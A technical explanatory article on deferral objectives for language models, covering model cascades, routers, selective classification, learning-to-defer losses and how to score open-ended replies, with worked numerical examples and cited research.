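# Deferral objectives for language models and model cascades

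## What it means for a language model to defer

A language model defers when it passes all or part of a query to another model, to a person, or back to the user instead of answering alone. Companies build systems that do this because a cheap model is often good enough and better help is expensive. A deferral objective is the loss or utility function that developers use to train such a system or to evaluate it once it is running.

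Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support assistant, which runs on a small model, that the shop has charged them twice. The assistant can do one of five things. It can answer with the information it has. It can call a larger model to write the reply, in which case the shop pays for both runs and the customer waits a little longer. It can pass the conversation to an employee, who writes the reply and whose time usually costs far more than running either model. It can decline to answer, which costs the shop nearly nothing but doesn't help the customer. Or it can ask which order the customer means. This costs the shop little, but the customer has to send another message, and their complaint still needs an answer.

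A system abstains when it gives no answer and nobody else takes over the query. Passing the query to the larger model or the employee, or asking the customer a question, is deferral. Applying this distinction takes some care. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into programs that check them, includes a grading prompt for customer-service replies. Under that prompt, a reply connects the user with a person if it transfers them to a live agent, opens a ticket for a human specialist or promises that a person will get in touch. Giving only a phone number does not count. This seems right, since the customer still has to do all the work of reaching someone.

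McKinsey estimated that human oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable running cost of one banking customer-service task, and tokens for 20% to 25%, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Estimates Human Review Makes Up Most Variable Costs* (2026). This is a single worked example, but it shows how a system could save on model calls by sending more queries to staff and still cost more overall.

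*To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes an assistant run by Intercom, which sells customer-service software. At each turn, the assistant either answers, offers the user a human, or hands over at once. A large language model used to make that choice. Intercom then trained a small text classifier that now makes it in 90% of cases, with an accuracy above 98%, and defers the rest, mostly very long or complex conversations, to a large language model. In a live comparison, the new system resolved more conversations and cut the cost per resolution by about 3%. These results are the vendor's own, but they matter more than the classifier's accuracy, because a correct escalation decision does not mean that the customer got help.

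### How a language model answers and learns

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. For a query x and a reply with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃, …, the probability of the whole reply is the product p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · … Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so repeating a query gives the same reply. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so replies to the same query can differ. Wide disagreement among sampled replies is a common warning that the model does not have the answer.

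Developers adjust these probabilities in two main ways after the model's initial training on a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of example replies that somebody has written or selected. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own replies, each reply receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Reinforcement learning suits deferral because the reward can account for each action, with a deduction for a wrong answer and a smaller one for a call to the large model.

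Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach models to choose, before answering, between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. They first let each model try every problem five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, while a multiple-choice science question needed three successes, because guessing is more likely to succeed there. In the simplest version of supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to output only the label, "solve" or "delegate". In reinforcement learning, it wrote out its reasons and a decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if not. Averaged over six models, label-only training preserved just 33.7% of the original maths performance, with individual models ranging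 from 2% to 89%, while reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of it. A model uses the same weights to judge a problem and to solve it, so training it to judge can damage its ability to solve.

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct.

### Ten queries through a cascade

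A cascade runs the small model first, then applies a deferral rule, a function that determines for each input whether to keep the small model's answer or defer to the large model. A router instead picks a model from the query alone. This avoids running the small model on queries that go straight to the large one, but the router has no draft answer to inspect when it chooses.

The table below follows ten invented queries through a cascade. The system keeps the small model's answer if its confidence is above 0.70, abstains if it is below 0.20, and otherwise calls the large model. The two middle columns show what each model would have answered, whether or not the system used it.

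| Query | Small model's confidence | Small model | Large model | Action | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | right | right | keep | right |
| 2 | 0.93 | right | right | keep | right |
| 3 | 0.90 | right | wrong | keep | right |
| 4 | 0.84 | wrong | right | keep | wrong |
| 5 | 0.78 | right | right | keep | right |
| 6 | 0.66 | wrong | right | defer | right |
| 7 | 0.58 | right | wrong | defer | wrong |
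| 8 | 0.49 | wrong | right | defer | right |
| 9 | 0.41 | wrong | wrong | defer | wrong |
| 10 | 0.15 | wrong | wrong | abstain | none |

Coverage is the share of queries that the system answers without abstaining or deferring, here 5 of 10, or 50%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answered queries, here 1 in 5, or 20%, because the system got only query 4 wrong. The deferral rate is the share of all queries that the small model passes on, here 4 of 10, or 40%.

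The whole system gets six queries right and three wrong, and leaves one unanswered. None of the numbers above measures this overall quality. The small model alone would get five right. The large model alone would get six right, the same as the cascade, but with ten calls to it instead of four. An oracle, a rule that knows in advance which model will be right, would call the large model only for queries 4, 6 and 8 and get eight right. The actual rule also called the large model on query 7 and lost the small model's correct answer.

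Raising the upper cut-off from 0.70 to 0.85 reduces coverage to 30% and selective risk to zero. The system then gets seven queries right but makes two more calls. This is an improvement if it raises team utility, the value of the whole system's output minus the cost of producing it. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong or missing one is worth 0, team utility rises as long as a call costs less than 0.5.

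The small model in the table also appears overconfident, though ten queries are limited evidence. Its average confidence is 67%, but it is right half the time. This matters less than it may seem for a threshold, which works well as long as confidence puts the queries in a good order. If every confidence and both cut-offs were halved, each decision would stay the same. Calibration becomes important when a developer wants to weigh the confidence directly against a price.

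### From the reject option to language model cascades

In the oldest form of the problem, a single classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, can reject an input instead of classifying it. Chow studied this in 1957 and again in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes an optimum rejection rule and relates the error rate to the reject rate. If an error carries a fixed penalty of 1 and a rejection a fixed penalty of c, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only when p exceeds 1 − c. A rejection penalty of 0.3 gives the cut-off of 0.70 used above.

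Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities are known. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, worked from a finite training sample and adopted the name selective classification. Their system pairs a classifier f with a selection function g, which equals 1 where the system answers and 0 where it rejects. Coverage is the average of g(x), and selective risk is the average of loss times g(x), divided by coverage. They focused mainly on achieving zero error on noise-free data. The best strategy in that case is to answer only where all the rules in the model class that fit the training data agree, rather than to threshold a confidence score. For linear classifiers, there are distributions on which any strategy that guarantees zero error must reject every input.

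*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) returned to thresholds and applied them to deep networks. Its method takes a trained network, uses the largest output probability as the confidence score, and searches a labelled sample for a cut-off that keeps selective risk below a chosen target with high probability. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the network was wrong about 6.5% of the time when it answered every image. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% of the images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. Geifman and El-Yaniv kept the classifier fixed as a first step, though they thought it reasonable to assume that the best results require training the classifier and the selection function together.

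In all this work, a rejected input leaves the system. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that somebody usually still has to decide, and that this decision-maker has weaknesses too. Suppose a model for detecting melanoma is poor at recognising non-pigmented melanoma and passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should have answered despite its low confidence. Madras et al. called the wider problem learning to defer, and proved that the reject option is the special case in which the next decision-maker has the same loss on every input. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then gave a loss for training the classifier and the deferral rule together.

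Cascades developed separately in computer vision, where fast early classifiers discarded the obvious negatives. In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) explained that a two-model cascade is a form of learning to defer in which the large model takes the expert's place. Their models were classifiers, but from 2023 researchers increasingly built cascades of language models as well, because small models are much cheaper to run than large ones. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which smaller models distilled from a large one handle the work and defer to it when the context requires. Some language models still defer to people. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the supply of human experts is limited, and the system learns its deferral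 rule while it runs, from feedback that arrives late and only for the queries it deferred.

### Why the most accurate model need not be the best partner

We could replace the small model in the table with a less accurate one that gets only queries 3, 7, 9 and 10 right, exactly the four that the large model gets wrong. If an oracle chooses which model answers each query, the new pair gets all ten right, while the old pair got eight. The new pair needs six calls to the large model instead of three, and a real deferral rule would have to recognise the four queries, which is hard. Still, a developer who chose the small model by its own accuracy would never have tried the less accurate one.

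Mozannar and Sontag give a geometric version. The data fall into two groups, and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. The classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. If it is trained to minimise errors on all the data, the line separates the classes well in neither group. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, the line fits only the smaller group, and the rule defers the larger group to the expert. The second classifier may well be less accurate on its own, but it is more accurate in combination with the expert.

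The example depends on the classifier being restricted to a straight line. Mozannar and Sontag show that if the classifier could represent any function, the best classifier for the team would also be the best one on its own, and only the deferral rule would need to take account of the expert. The two goals therefore conflict only if there is some limit on what the model can learn. Small models in cascades are small by design, so there is good reason to expect such a limit, but experiments are needed to measure how much it hurts performance on real queries.

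An early experiment in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gave results that are not very encouraging. The paper studied a person who either accepts a model's recommendation or redoes the task from scratch. A rational person accepts when the model's confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β), where a is the person's own accuracy, λ the cost of doing the task and β the penalty for a mistake. If the person is always right, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.75. Below the threshold, the person redoes the task, so the model's accuracy there does not help the team, and training should concentrate on the answers that people will accept.

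On synthetic data built to show the effect, training a linear model for team utility lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points, from 85.8%, and raised expected utility from 0.524 to just over 0.6. But expected utility gives credit for the probability that the model places on the true answer. When Bansal and colleagues counted right and wrong decisions instead, utility fell on all four real datasets (two on credit, one on reoffending, one on hospital deaths) with both kinds of model they tried. The argument that accuracy is the wrong target still holds, but it doesn't follow that training on team utility fixes the problem.

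The first of two recurring questions in research on deferral is whether training a model to improve the whole system's score beats putting a well-designed confidence threshold on a model trained in the ordinary way. The threshold needs no retraining, and Jitkrittum and colleagues note that it often performs about as well as more complicated changes to training, even though it ignores the next model's errors.

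The second question is how to score the team when the output is open-ended text. The table marks every output "right" or "wrong", which works for a classifier. But a reply about a double charge may explain the refund correctly and omit how long it takes, or get the policy right and the tone badly wrong. Somebody has to decide how much better the larger model's reply was before anyone can say whether calling that model was worth the price.

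## The deferral loss and the rule that minimises it

When every answer is either right or wrong, the quality of a cascade comes down to how often the answer that reaches the user is wrong. Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the small and the large model's answers to a query x, and y the correct answer. The deferral rule r(x) equals 0 if the system keeps the small model's answer and 1 if it defers. Jitkrittum and colleagues look for the rule that minimises

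P(h₁(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) + P(h₂(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 1), subject to P(r(x) = 1) ≤ τ.

Each model's mistakes count only on the queries where the system uses its answer. The cap τ is the largest share of queries that may go to the large model. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) allows for the same kind of cap when the helper is a person with limited time.

The other form of the objective drops the cap and charges a price c for every deferral:

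P(h₁(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0) + P(h₂(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 1) + c · P(r(x) = 1).

The penalty c for deferring is measured in errors. If a call costs the shop 2 cents and a wrong answer costs it 40 cents, c is 0.05. A shop that pays per call will usually find this form easier to use, while a shop with a fixed number of staff or machines knows its τ. The loss can also weight the helper's mistakes. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) adds β to the loss for every deferral, and a further α if the helper is wrong.

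### Deriving the optimal rule

Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities that the small and the large model answer x correctly. If the system keeps the small model's answer, its expected loss on x is 1 − p₁(x). If it defers, the expected loss is 1 − p₂(x) + c. In the cost form nothing ties one query to another, so the best rule takes the smaller of these two numbers each time. It defers when

1 − p₂(x) + c < 1 − p₁(x), that is, when p₂(x) − p₁(x) > c.

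Jitkrittum and colleagues reach the same result by starting from a system that never defers and adding the change in loss from each deferral. The total loss is then P(h₁(x) ≠ y) plus the average of r(x) · (p₁(x) − p₂(x) + c). The rule does not affect the first term, so it should set r(x) to 1 exactly where the bracket is negative. A wrong decision on a query raises the expected loss on that query by the absolute value of the bracket.

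With c = 0.15, three invented queries come out as follows.

| Query | p₁ | p₂ | Gain, p₂ − p₁ | Loss if kept | Loss if deferred | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | keep |
| B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 | defer |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 | keep |

The small model is weakest on query C, but the system should keep its answer because the large model is hardly better. Any threshold on p₁ high enough to defer B also defers C, which adds 0.10 to the total loss. How well confidence alone works depends on how often real queries resemble C (see the section on confidence thresholds).

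The table also shows how the deferral penalty relates to the cap on deferrals. If the system may defer one query in three, it should defer B, and any penalty between 0.05 and 0.35 leads to that choice. If it may defer two in three, no penalty makes it defer exactly two, because A and C have the same gain. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore need mild assumptions about the distribution of queries to show that every cap has a matching penalty.

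If a query has one correct answer and both models decode greedily, each model's probability of answering correctly is either 0 or 1, and the optimal rule becomes the oracle. A real deferral rule can't tell every query apart, so in practice p₁ = 0.50 means that the small model correctly answers half of the queries that the rule can't distinguish from B.

*Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) starts from the same comparison, considering whether the strong model would improve the outcome as well as whether the weak one is wrong. It estimates the gain from how much the two models' responses disagree, without needing to know the correct answers. This makes sense when the models give the same answer, because the gain is then zero, but disagreement alone doesn't show which model is right.

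*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that a person might outperform even a model that makes the best possible use of x, because the person may have information missing from x, as a doctor does after examining the patient. A large model given the same text as the small one has no such extra information, so it can only do better where the small model doesn't make the best possible use of the text.

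### Thresholds from payoffs and costs

Abstention is simpler because no second model enters the comparison. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, give 1 − t points for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t,

so it should answer only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake costs 0.85. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose 0.05 on average by answering.

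*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a different scale, which test designers would print in the instructions: 1 point for a correct answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying this scale by 1 − t gives the scale above, so both lead to the same decisions. They can still have different effects in training, because at t = 0.99 the penalty is 99 points on one scale and 0.99 on the other, and a few queries with very large penalties can dominate the updates. At t = 0, both scales reduce to ordinary grading, under which even a wild guess is worth making.

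An operator who pays for human review can calculate the threshold for acting from two costs. In *Act or Escalate?* by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), escalating a decision costs c_ℓ in labour, and acting on a wrong one costs c_w. This is Chow's reject option with c_ℓ/c_w as the rejection penalty, so the system should act when its probability p of being right exceeds 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. A model that overstates its chances by 10 points will act when its true chance of being right is as low as 65%, where the expected cost of an error is 1.4 times the cost of a review.

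Language models do not adopt such thresholds by default. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models a stated accuracy for each prediction and let them choose between acting and escalating. Based on a linear fit, GPT-5-mini would escalate half of its decisions at an accuracy of 53%, and GPT-5-nano would do so at 91%, although neither model's prompt mentioned the cost of an error.

The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right only with probability q, escalating has an expected cost of c_ℓ + (1 − q)c_w, and the system should escalate when q − p > c_ℓ/c_w. This is the rule for two models with c = c_ℓ/c_w. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time lowers the threshold in the example from 75% to 65%. This effect is easy to overlook when the reviewer's decisions are also used as the correct answers.

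The same scale covers a system that can keep the small model's answer, defer or abstain. Keeping is worth p₁ − t, deferring is worth p₂ − t − c, and abstaining is worth 0. With t = 0.4 and c = 0.15, the system still keeps A and defers B. On C, keeping is worth −0.10 and deferring −0.20, so the system should abstain.

### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Developers train neural networks by following the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in the weights. The deferral loss counts mistakes, so it changes in jumps. A small change in the weights leaves nearly every answer and decision the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

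Searching directly for the best pair is also hard. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues considered problems with two labels, where one straight line separates the classes and another separates the queries to defer from the rest. They proved that, even if some pair of lines makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most theorists believe they are not. Without deferral, finding an error-free line is easy. They also wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which a commercial solver can solve exactly, but only for datasets of moderate size.

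The usual remedy is a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the count. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by adding "defer" to the list of classes. The network gives a score to each of K classes and to "defer", and a softmax turns the K + 1 scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For an example with the correct label y, the loss is

−log P(y) − [expert is right] · log P(defer),

where the bracket equals 1 if the expert got the example right and 0 otherwise. When the expert is wrong, this is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. When the expert is right, training raises two probabilities that compete with each other. A fee fits in as well: a fee of 0.2 lowers the weight on the second term from 1 to 0.8 when the expert is right.

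Suppose three classes have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on some input, and the expert is right with probability 0.8. The loss is smallest when the network outputs these four numbers divided by their sum, 1.8, which gives about 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06 for the classes and 0.44 for "defer". "Defer" correctly has the largest output, because the expert is more likely to be right than the best class. But the output for the best class is 0.33, not its true probability of 0.6, so an operator can't read it as a confidence.

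Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) defines this to mean that as the surrogate loss approaches its lowest possible value, the deferral loss does too. Plausible surrogates can be inconsistent. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks an expert and decides whether to buy that expert extra information. Expert 1 has an expected cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, and expert 2 costs 0.20 either way, so the system should pick expert 1 and buy nothing. A surrogate that multiplies the exponential losses for the two decisions ends up scoring each expert by twice the square root of the product of its two costs. That gives 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2, so the surrogate wrongly favours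 expert 2 because expert 1's score includes the high cost of an option the system should never use.

Consistency is a guarantee that assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues constructed data on which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together make no errors, but none of the earlier surrogates or confidence-score methods they tried found a good pair. They designed a surrogate that recovers an error-free pair whenever the model class contains one. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that several surrogates for more than one expert lack this property because they extend earlier losses that lacked it.

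Consistent surrogates can also cause problems in training. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that extending the Mozannar and Sontag loss to several experts multiplies the weight of an example by one plus the number of experts who get it right. An example that four experts get right counts five times as much as one that none of them gets right, though the classifier is most needed on the second. Their alternative uses separate outputs to estimate the class probabilities and each expert's chance of being right. It beat the older loss in all 36 matched comparisons on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. This is good evidence about the loss, but it comes from image classification, not text.

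### One-stage and two-stage training

In one-stage training, the developer trains the answering model and the deferral rule together on a surrogate like the one above, so the model does not have to learn to answer queries that the helper handles well. In two-stage training, the models are already trained and the developer trains only the rule. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives practical reasons for using two-stage training with language models: strong models already exist, retraining them is very expensive, and outsiders may not have access to the private data used to train them.

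Two-stage training needs every model's results on a set of labelled queries. Each model's loss on a query is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, plus its fee. A standard surrogate trains the router to put high probability on models with low loss, weighting each model by the largest possible loss minus its actual loss. If the small model is free and the large one has a fee of 0.15, the largest possible loss is 1.15. Over many similar queries, the small model's weight averages p₁ + 0.15 and the large model's averages p₂. The best-fitting router therefore calls the large model exactly when p₂ − p₁ > 0.15, which is the optimal rule. On query B, the average weights are 0.65 for the small model and 0.85 for the large one, so the router calls the large model.

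Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues prove that this surrogate is consistent and bound the error. If the surrogate loss is u above its minimum, the deferral loss is at most 2√(C₀u) above its minimum, where C₀ is the largest cost. The bound shrinks to zero as u does, but with C₀ = 1.15 and u = 0.01 it still allows an excess of 0.21, so it is too loose to be very informative about a half-trained router.

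Two-stage training can only find the best rule for the models it is given. If the small model fails on the same queries as the large one, no deferral rule can correct those mistakes. Cortes and colleagues describe a more ordinary failure, in which one model is best on most queries and the router learns to choose it nearly every time, even though cheaper or more specialised models are available.

Terven and colleagues compared the two approaches for abstention, using Qwen3-14B. Reinforcement learning that changed the answering model brought no consistent gain. Compared with a calibrated confidence filter, a separate selector trained to judge the unchanged model's answers raised coverage on a set of trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. The comparison was uneven because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement-learning run from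 504, but the results do not support the idea that the answering model has to change.

### What changes when the output is text

A classifier with ten classes can be given an eleventh called "defer". A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁹⁴ different replies of 20 tokens, too many to give each its own output. Adding "defer" to the vocabulary doesn't reproduce the surrogate either, because "defer" would compete with possible next tokens such as "The", whose probability is not the probability that the reply will be correct.

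The probability of the whole reply is no better substitute. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 0.95, the whole reply has a probability of only 0.36, and the probability of a correct answer may be split among many wordings. Computing the loss also requires judging whether each reply is correct, which is a separate problem when replies can be partly right.

A classifier gives its answer all at once, but a language model writes token by token, so there is also a choice of when to defer. An early mistake can spoil what follows. Rayan and Tewari distinguish deferring the whole output, deferring everything from some position onwards, and deferring single tokens. The last two need separate rules. The rule for single tokens uses the query and the text written so far, while in the rule for deferring from some position onwards, the position depends only on the query.

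Developers have put the rule for decisions about a whole query in three places. The first is a scorer outside the answering model, which leaves that model unchanged and so works even when the developer can only access it through an API. Many routers use a small BERT-family text classifier as the scorer. Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *IntroLM*, object that such classifiers commonly read only 512 tokens, too few for a query that comes with long documents.

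IntroLM instead adds an output head, a small classifier, to the model. The system appends a special marker to the query, and the head uses the model's internal state at that marker to estimate whether the model will answer correctly. The extra weights act only on the marker, and the model does not use the marker when generating the reply, so the replies stay the same. In tests with Qwen3-8B, about 90% of the time the head gave a higher score to a query the model would get right than to one it would get wrong, 14 points better than a large BERT-type classifier. Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues also report up to 50% fewer calls to the large model at equal reliability. However, their measure of reliability counts every deferred query as a success, which sets p₂ to 1.

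The third place is the text itself. In *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024) train a model to end each answer with one of two new tokens, "confident" if its answer to that training question was right and "unconfident" if it was wrong. *I Don't Know* (2024) adds a token that receives probability the model would otherwise give to a wrong continuation. In *RelayLLM* (2026), the small model writes a command that calls the large model for a set number of tokens, and then the small model continues. All three methods change the weights that produce the answers, so they carry the risk to accuracy that Yang and colleagues found when they trained models to output only "solve" or "delegate".

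A scorer or a head returns a number, so an operator can move the cut-off when prices change. If a model instead writes "I don't know", training fixes the trade-off unless the prompt states the threshold. Chuang and colleagues avoid this by applying a cut-off to the probability of "confident" relative to "unconfident".

IntroLM and the tokens of Chuang and colleagues both learn from a label that records only whether the small model was right. They estimate p₁, so any cut-off that sends query B to the large model also sends query C. To follow the optimal rule, a developer has to train the same head or token on the difference between the two models' results.

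## Scoring the team when answers are open-ended

A reply about a double charge can be partly right, so scoring it takes a number q(x, a) for how good reply a is as an answer to query x. Team utility then becomes the average over queries of

q(x, delivered reply) − λₘ · money − λₜ · delay − λₕ · human effort.

The formula deducts λₘ points of quality for each cent spent on models, λₜ for each second of waiting and λₕ for each minute of staff time. Wages belong only in the staff-time term, because including them elsewhere would count them twice.

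Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, use a budget instead of prices. They maximise the average quality of whatever the cascade outputs, while keeping its average running cost below a limit. A kept query costs c₁ and a deferred one c₁ + c₂, because the small model has already run. Since the system pays c₁ either way, it drops out of the decision. If a₁ and a₂ are the two models' replies, the best rule defers when

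E[q(x, a₂) − q(x, a₁) | what the rule can observe] > c,

where c is the extra money, delay and effort, converted into points. If q can only be 0 or 1, the left side is p₂ − p₁, as before. For a router, c is lower by the cost of the small model's run. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) applies this trade-off to routers, with a parameter λ that weighs cost against the reward each model's reply will probably earn.

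If a full point of quality is worth 40 cents to the shop, a call to the large model costs 0.05 points, as before. Six seconds of waiting, at 0.01 points each, add 0.06, so the shop should call the large model if it expects a gain of more than 0.11. An employee who needs five minutes at 30 cents a minute costs 3.75 points, nearly four times the whole quality scale, so no improvement could justify involving a person at these prices. Shops still involve people because some bad replies cost far more than 40 cents, and q has to reflect that.

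### Comparing a reply with a reference

The easiest way to get q is to compare each reply with one that a person wrote. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, and BLEURT is a small language model trained to reproduce human ratings of text quality. Both work only if good replies resemble the reference, which is a reasonable assumption for translation but much less so for advice. For translation, Gupta and colleagues trained their deferral rule to predict the difference between the two models' BLEURT scores, which is the gain in the formula.

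*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) describes a cascade that runs several small models on each query and calls a large one if their outputs differ in meaning. On French-to-English translation, the cascade matched the large model's BLEURT score of 0.747 with 40% of its computation. But the choice of which queries to defer barely affected the score. Averaged over all deferral rates, the best cascade scored 0.7470 and random deferral scored 0.7438. BLEURT doesn't show how much a difference of 0.003 matters to a reader, so an operator can't weigh it against the price of calling the large model.

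Soiffer and colleagues also used BLEURT as one of the measures for comparing the small models' outputs, which could favour their method. They therefore repeated the tests with a translation metric that needs no reference and with a language model judging the summaries. Their method kept its advantage over rules that use token probabilities.

Textual entailment, which holds when one text follows from another, works better for reworded replies. A reply counts as correct if it and the reference each follow from the other. But this makes the score binary again, and a long reply rarely matches a reference in every detail (see the section on confidence thresholds).

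### Counting claims, and what a vague answer is worth

A long reply can also be scored claim by claim. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split replies into short claims and have a language model check each against Wikipedia. If 18 of 20 claims have support, the risk is 10%. On 500 hand-labelled claims, the checker's precision was 92% and its recall about 90%.

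A reply can score well on precision by containing very little, so Goren and colleagues also measure how much information it retains. A claim carries more information when it fits fewer things. For example, "born in London" fits fewer people than "born in England".

Both measures let developers score a hedged answer, which falls between a full answer and an abstention. For example, a model that is unsure of Amelia Earhart's exact date of birth can still give the year. Goren and colleagues' method replaces each uncertain claim with the most specific weaker version that passes a confidence threshold. Across five models and two benchmarks, it gave a better trade-off between errors and retained information than seven alternatives. It improved on deleting uncertain claims by up to 36%.

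Vague answers also make deferral less valuable. Suppose an exact date is worth 1 if right and −2 if wrong, while the year alone is worth 0.6 and is almost certain to be right. A small model that is 70% sure of the date earns 0.1 on average by giving the date. A large model that is sure to get the date right adds 0.9 to that, but only 0.4 to what the small model would earn by giving the year. A developer who leaves out the vague option will therefore call the large model too often.

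The main weakness of this kind of scoring is that every claim counts equally towards the risk, whether it concerns a birthday or a drug dose. It also needs facts that someone can check, so Goren and colleagues limit their measurements to factual text.

### Rubrics and language models as judges

A rubric lists what a good reply should contain and how many points each item earns. For the double charge, it might give two points for confirming the refund, one for saying how long it takes and one for tone. Whoever writes the rubric decides how much tone is worth compared with the refund, but others can see and dispute that decision. When there are thousands of replies to score, a language model often applies the rubric.

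How well that works depends on the task. For *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) trained a grader that agreed with human experts in 66% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other in 71%. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), which presents a rubric for educational feedback, concludes that language models cannot yet replace human judges without bias, and warns that the models' scores may deviate even when people wrote all the feedback.

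Length is a common source of bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested preferred longer replies, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Many judges also favour their own output, but this bias is hard to measure because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model that is much better than its rival is right to prefer its own replies. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates justified preference from bias by using tasks with known answers. Judges still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on tasks they were bad at, but did so less when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

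A judge's bias affects deferral only if it differs between the two models. If the judge adds 0.10 to every reply, the difference in quality stays the same. If the large model is itself the judge and adds 0.10 only to its own replies, a system meant to defer when the gain exceeds 0.15 will defer whenever the true gain exceeds 0.05. The same happens if the large model writes longer replies and the judge gives longer replies higher scores. The developer would then see a higher score and a larger bill, with little improvement for users.

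Judges also cost money. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) leaves them out of its comparison of deferral scores because the extra generation adds to the cost that a cascade is supposed to reduce. That cost is a good reason not to run a judge on every live query, but it matters less when a developer uses the judge once, to label training data.

### Preferences and how strong they are

People often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to give either a number. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' replies, has collected millions of such choices. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, used up to 1.5 million of them to train a model that reads a prompt and gives each of 130 language models a coefficient θ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, model B beats model A with probability

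1 / (1 + exp(θ_A − θ_B)).

Their router then picks models to maximise the expected win rate against chosen opponents while keeping the average cost under a cap. In January 2025, it took first place on Chatbot Arena, 25 points ahead of the previous leader.

A win rate shows which reply is better but not whether either is any good, which matters if the system could also call a person. Frick and colleagues address this by using the votes in which people judged both replies bad. The probability of such a vote is 1/(1 + φ_A + φ_B), where φ is the exponential of a model's coefficient. This probability is a third when both models have φ = 1 and about 5% when both have φ = 9. The win rate is even in both cases, but only the first gives the system much reason to call a person.

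The deeper problem is that a preference, unlike a cost, has no magnitude. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only which reply people prefer can always find the best model. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, and another improves the style of two replies, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two comparisons to one, even though its improvements total only 0.4.

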